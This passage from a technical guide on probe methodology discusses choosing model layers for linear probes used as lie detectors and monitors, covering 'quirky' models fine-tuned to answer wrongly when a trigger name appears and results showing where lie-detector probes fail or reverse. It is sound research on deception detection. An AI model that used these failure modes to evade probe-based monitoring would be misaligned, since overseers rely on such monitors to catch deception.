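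- **The whole layer curve.** A sharp peak and a plateau can have the same maximum. Jeon and colleagues, who found that choosing on validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average, also recommend plotting the curve for the same network with random weights.
- **The last layer's score.** Tune the last-layer probe in the same way and score it on the same test data, so that readers can see what the choice of layer gained.
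- **An interval.** Calculate it on test data for both the chosen layer's score and its lead over the last layer.

Related examples also have to stay together when the data are resampled to compute a confidence interval. Jung and colleagues resampled whole stories and recalculated the difference between two predictors each time. With nested cross-validation, the standard deviation of the five outer scores can't replace a confidence interval, because the probes share much of their training data, as Baygin and colleagues point out.

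A confidence interval for a fixed layer accounts for random variation in the test examples, but not for the chance that a different training or validation sample would have led to a different layer. To include that, the researcher has to resample the training and validation data too, and choose the layer again each time.

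## When the data in use differ from the data used to choose the layer

Choosing a layer on validation data keeps selection bias out of the reported score, but a probe on that layer may still fail on other kinds of text. Validation examples normally come from the same source as the training examples. When the probe is used as a monitor, the topics may be new, the conversations may be longer, or the model may have started to behave differently.

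Suppose that in the training and validation data, the false statements are exactly those that follow an instruction to lie. A probe at layer 6 might separate the classes by detecting the instruction, while a probe at layer 18 detects falsehood itself. Both would classify every validation example correctly. Let q be the share of cases in use where the statement is false and follows the instruction, or is true and doesn't. The layer 18 probe is still always right, but the layer 6 probe has accuracy q, which is no better than guessing at q = 0.5 and worse below that.

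A larger validation set reduces selection bias but doesn't solve this problem, because a million more examples in which the two cues agree still wouldn't distinguish between the layers. A rule that breaks ties in favour of the earliest layer would even pick layer 6.

### Models that give Bob wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models in which two such cues can differ, to test whether the truth can be recovered with a probe when the model's answers are false.

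The 96 "quirky" models come from fine-tuning eight base models (six sizes of Pythia, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B) separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition set, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 21 + 34 = 65.

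The researchers trained linear probes at every layer on Alice's prompts, with up to 4,000 examples, and then applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so the training labels don't determine which of the two a probe will track. They therefore scored the probes on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, so that a probe that tracks the truth gets an AUROC of 1 and one that tracks Bob's answers gets 0.

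Logistic regression probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth. In later layers the results were less predictable, and some probes tracked the model's wrong answer instead. Early layers gave little signal of any kind. The failures in later layers make sense if the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, which in these prompts is the model's answer.

The last layer still encoded the truth on Bob's prompts. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on those prompts with the correct labels, it reached an AUROC of about 0.862 at that layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's prompts. An ordinary layer sweep on either set of prompts would therefore have shown the last layer to be usable. But a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn a direction there that meant something else on Bob's.

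A harder test combined two shifts. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest quarter of questions and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter, since people can only label the questions they are able to answer. They reported the share of a performance gap that each probe recovered:

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is an AUROC of 0.53, from a last-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. The ceiling is 0.87, from a last-layer probe trained on the truth with Alice's prompts. Plain logistic regression recovered 68% of the gap. The best method, a logistic regression on two vectors per question, one for each possible answer, recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79.

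Two other methods, which look for a truth direction largely without labels, recovered only 54%, but their scores on Alice's prompts predicted their scores on Bob's quite well. With logistic regression, a high score on Alice's prompts was much less predictive of the score on Bob's, so the choice of layer matters more.

### The Earliest Informative Layer rule

To choose a layer without any of Bob's labels, Mallen and colleagues proposed the Earliest Informative Layer rule. A layer l counts as informative if

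AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 · (AUROC_max − 0.5)

where both scores come from validation data like the training data, and AUROC_max is the highest score at any layer. The rule picks the earliest informative layer. If there is none, it falls back on the middle layer, but with this formula that can only happen when every layer scores below 0.5.

If the best AUROC is 0.96, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.46 = 0.937. Suppose layer 9 scores 0.91, layer 11 scores 0.94 and layer 20 scores 0.96. The rule picks layer 11, the first of these above the threshold. Layer 11 scores 0.02 lower than layer 20 on familiar data, but it may lose less on unfamiliar data. The one-standard-error rule also favors early layers, but only those whose gap from the best score could be due to noise. The margin used here doesn't shrink as the validation set grows.

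Mallen and colleagues proposed the rule because middle layers transferred best in their own models, and they cite two earlier studies with the same pattern. They then used the rule to report results for their own models, so the recovered 75% isn't an independent test of the rule. It is still good evidence that probes can find the truth behind Bob's answers.

The shift is also unusually clean. Every quirky model has a single trigger word and one kind of mistake per dataset, and most of the fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning all the weights instead lowered the average recovered share slightly, from 56% to 53%.

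The rule protects against late layers that follow the model's output but not against early layers that respond to the wording of the prompt, a problem that has affected some lie detectors.

### Lie detectors at layers 4 and 5

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026) tested eight earlier probes and a new one on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For each probe, the researchers held out part of its training data and chose the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC. In Llama 3.3 70B, the chosen layer was usually between 18 and 34, counting from zero.

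The researchers used the layer chosen by the selection method for all but two probes, for which they replaced layers 4 and 5 with 22 and 36. One of these, the instruction probe, was trained on true statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The other, the self-description probe, was trained on a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered once with "Yes" and once with "No".

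The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct answers above false ones. Below 0.5, a probe ranks the false answers higher.

| Test | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Self-description probe, layer 5 | Self-description probe, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer follows the system prompt that produced it | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Both answers follow the character's system prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
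| The false answer is the more likely text | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| The false answer matches a character's private belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| The false answer obeys a formatting instruction | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

Probes on the early layers mostly score close to chance (0.5). Probes on the later layers score further from 0.5 in all ten comparisons, so those layers contain a stronger signal, but in five of the ten the signal is reversed. At layer 36, the self-description probe ranks every false answer above every correct one when the false answer matches the character's belief.

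Layer 4 was probably chosen because the instruction probe's validation data contain the same honest and dishonest instructions as its training data, and even an early layer can encode a word like "dishonest" from the prompt. The Earliest Informative Layer rule wouldn't have helped. The layer with the top score always counts as informative, so on the same validation scores the rule would have picked layers 4 and 5 or even earlier ones.

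The researchers chose the replacement layers without using the test labels, by performance on a separate role-play dataset from 2023. They also point out that the original developers of the probes had chosen layers in a similar way. But the selection data and the main tests both involve role-play, so they are more alike than data from two unrelated domains would be. The researchers also switched layers for only two probes, after the standard procedure had given a result that looked wrong. They describe the switch as an advantage for those probes, and it means that the comparison between probes didn't follow one fixed procedure.

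The choice of layer can't explain most of the failures in this study. The new probe and one of the older probes both read layer 20 at the token that marks the end of the model's turn. The new probe was also trained on facts about chemical symbols, including questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. When both answers followed the character's prompt, the older probe scored 0.885 and the new one 0.976. On the formatting test, the older probe scored 0.105 and the new one 1.000.

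The researchers designed the new training data with these confounders in mind, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Still, adding examples in which truth and obedience differ changed the result far more than moving the other probes to later layers did. Such examples also make validation more useful, because a probe will misclassify them at any layer where it detects only obedience.

### When the best layer depends on the test domain

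*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of layer affects transfer between datasets. Its probes predict whether a question is unanswerable. A question may be unanswerable because a maths problem leaves out a quantity needed to solve it, because a passage doesn't contain the answer, or because nobody can settle the question, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics.

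A probe was trained on each dataset and tested, unchanged, on the others. Within a dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98 in all six models. Across datasets, it was much lower and depended on how the layer had been picked.

The main analysis used one layer per model for all four core datasets, chosen for the best average cross-validated score within the datasets. Labels from the test dataset therefore somewhat influenced the choice of layer. In a stricter version, each probe's layer was chosen using only its training dataset. The table shows the average AUROC for five of the models when probes were trained on one dataset and tested on another.

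| Model | One layer chosen on all four datasets | Layer chosen on the training dataset alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.834 | 0.766 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.808 | 0.720 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.757 | 0.670 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.682 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.717 | 0.721 |

The stricter choice lowered the score by 0.045 to 0.088 in four models and made almost no difference in Granite. It also raised the number of models whose signal counted as dataset-specific from four of six, with the shared layer, to all six. Before the first transfer run, the researchers had decided to call the signal dataset-specific if the average between datasets was 0.65 or less, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets.

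Adding two more datasets changed the shared layer in three models, from layer 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B, from 26 to 31 in Granite and from 32 to 31 in Gemma 4 12B. With the original layers, transfer scores between maths problems and passages ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 across the six models. With the new layers, the lowest score for the same pairs of datasets was 0.38.

Kamiński and colleagues also trained probes on all domains but one and tested the probes from every layer on the domain they had left out. They reported the best layer's score as an optimistic upper bound, because picking that layer requires labels from the new domain. For Gemma 4 31B, the bounds were 0.780 for maths, 0.939 for passages and 0.812 for unanswerable questions.

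This kind of upper bound is useful for negative results, because if the best layer for a domain still does badly, a poor choice of layer can't be the reason. It is a much weaker guide to how well a probe would work in practice. In the four smaller models, only one to four layers came within 0.02 of the best score, so a layer chosen on other data could easily fall outside that range.

Depth mattered most when the researchers moved from single questions to conversations. In the 423 test conversations, the user reveals a task piece by piece, and the probe must predict whether the model still lacks information it needs. Probes trained on such conversations did well at every layer after the embedding, with AUROCs from 0.885 to 0.934. Probes trained on single questions scored 0.77 to 0.85 at their best layer, which was the first or second. At middle and late layers, where they had worked best on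 single questions, they scored only 0.20 to 0.55 in three of the four models tested. A probe's performance on a new kind of data can therefore vary widely by layer, even when probes trained on that kind of data perform similarly across layers.

The researchers found that part of the early layers' signal came from surface features of the text, so this result favours early layers less than it seems to. When they compared only turns at the same position in a conversation, the single-question probes' scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.79. A simple word-count classifier trained on the conversations reached 0.79 in the same comparison.

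### Corrupted images

Odonnat and colleagues varied how much the test data differed from the training data and kept the rest of the experiment the same. They trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with changed contrast, snow, motion blur or one of two kinds of noise. They used three levels of corruption and 15 image models.

As the corruption grew, the best depth shifted to earlier layers, and its advantage over the last layer's residual stream increased. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated datasets because the classes and training images stayed the same.

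They picked the best depth by accuracy on the corrupted test images, searching all eight places in each block, so the experiment shows that a better layer existed but not that anyone could have found it with clean images. Luck probably contributed little, since the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images.

Odonnat and colleagues relate the trend to the "tunnel effect", which other researchers described in networks trained for a single task. In these networks, the classes are linearly separable by an intermediate layer, and the remaining layers mainly compress them. This compression does little harm on familiar images but can remove distinctions that matter on unfamiliar ones.

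In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) compared classifiers on intermediate layers with classifiers on the penultimate layer, the one just before the network's output. The intermediate-layer classifiers often performed better when the data shifted, even when only the original data were available for training. In many cases they performed nearly as well as a penultimate-layer classifier retrained on a few examples from the new distribution.

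### Choosing on one shifted domain and scoring on another

A better way to prepare for a shift is to include one in the selection. With labelled data from at least three domains, the procedure is:

1. Train a probe at every layer on domain A.
2. Score these probes on domain B and choose the layer with the highest score.
3. Score the probe from that layer once on domain C.
4. Repeat with the domains in other roles, and report every score and every chosen layer.

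The score on C is fair because no labels from C influenced the choice. It also measures how a layer chosen under one shift performs under another. With four domains, a researcher can train on two, choose on the third and score on the fourth, which gives 12 combinations. If the chosen layers vary widely across these combinations, the data don't support a single choice.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) comes close to this procedure. The project trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. To find the best one, it compared the probes in pairs on validation data, using only datasets on which neither probe had been trained. The best was a difference-of-means probe at layer 21 of 40. On test data, it averaged 92.8% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on each dataset.

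The validation and test examples were different, but they came from the same 18 datasets. Using different examples removes most of the effect of luck with individual examples, but the result doesn't show how the winner would do on a new dataset. The percentage also makes the result look better than it is. If the best probe for a two-choice dataset is 62% accurate, guessing, at 50%, already achieves 81% of that accuracy.

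The main limit of choosing a layer on a shifted domain is that the shift in use may resemble neither B nor C. In the lie-detector results, for example, the self-description probe scores 0.643 at layer 36 and 0.409 at layer 5 on the test in which false answers are more likely. But layer 36 scores 0.000 on the test with a character's private belief. For the instruction probe, layer 22 beats layer 4 on the belief test but scores 0.170 on the formatting test, where layer 4 is at chance.

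Using more domains to choose the layer reduces this risk if the domains differ in the ways that matter. For a lie detector, adding a domain in which lying means disobeying the system prompt helps more than adding another set of true and false statements about cities. A few dozen labeled examples from the setting where the probe will be used are better still, because they can at least reveal whether the probe ranks examples backwards.

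With enough of those labels, retraining the probe may help more than choosing another layer. In the conversation experiment, probes trained on single questions reached at most 0.85, even with the layer chosen on the test data, while probes trained on other conversations reached about 0.93.

Without labels from the new setting, it may still be possible to detect that the data have changed. Mallen and colleagues collected the probe scores from all layers into one vector x for each example. They computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these vectors on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual each new example was:

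distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With the best probes, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. It requires no examples of wrong answers and no choice of layer. But on questions about who wrote a book, where the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, the AUROC was still between 0.72 and 0.88. The distance therefore partly reflects the change of name from Alice to Bob. Someone still has to label some of the flagged examples to find out whether the probe fails on them.
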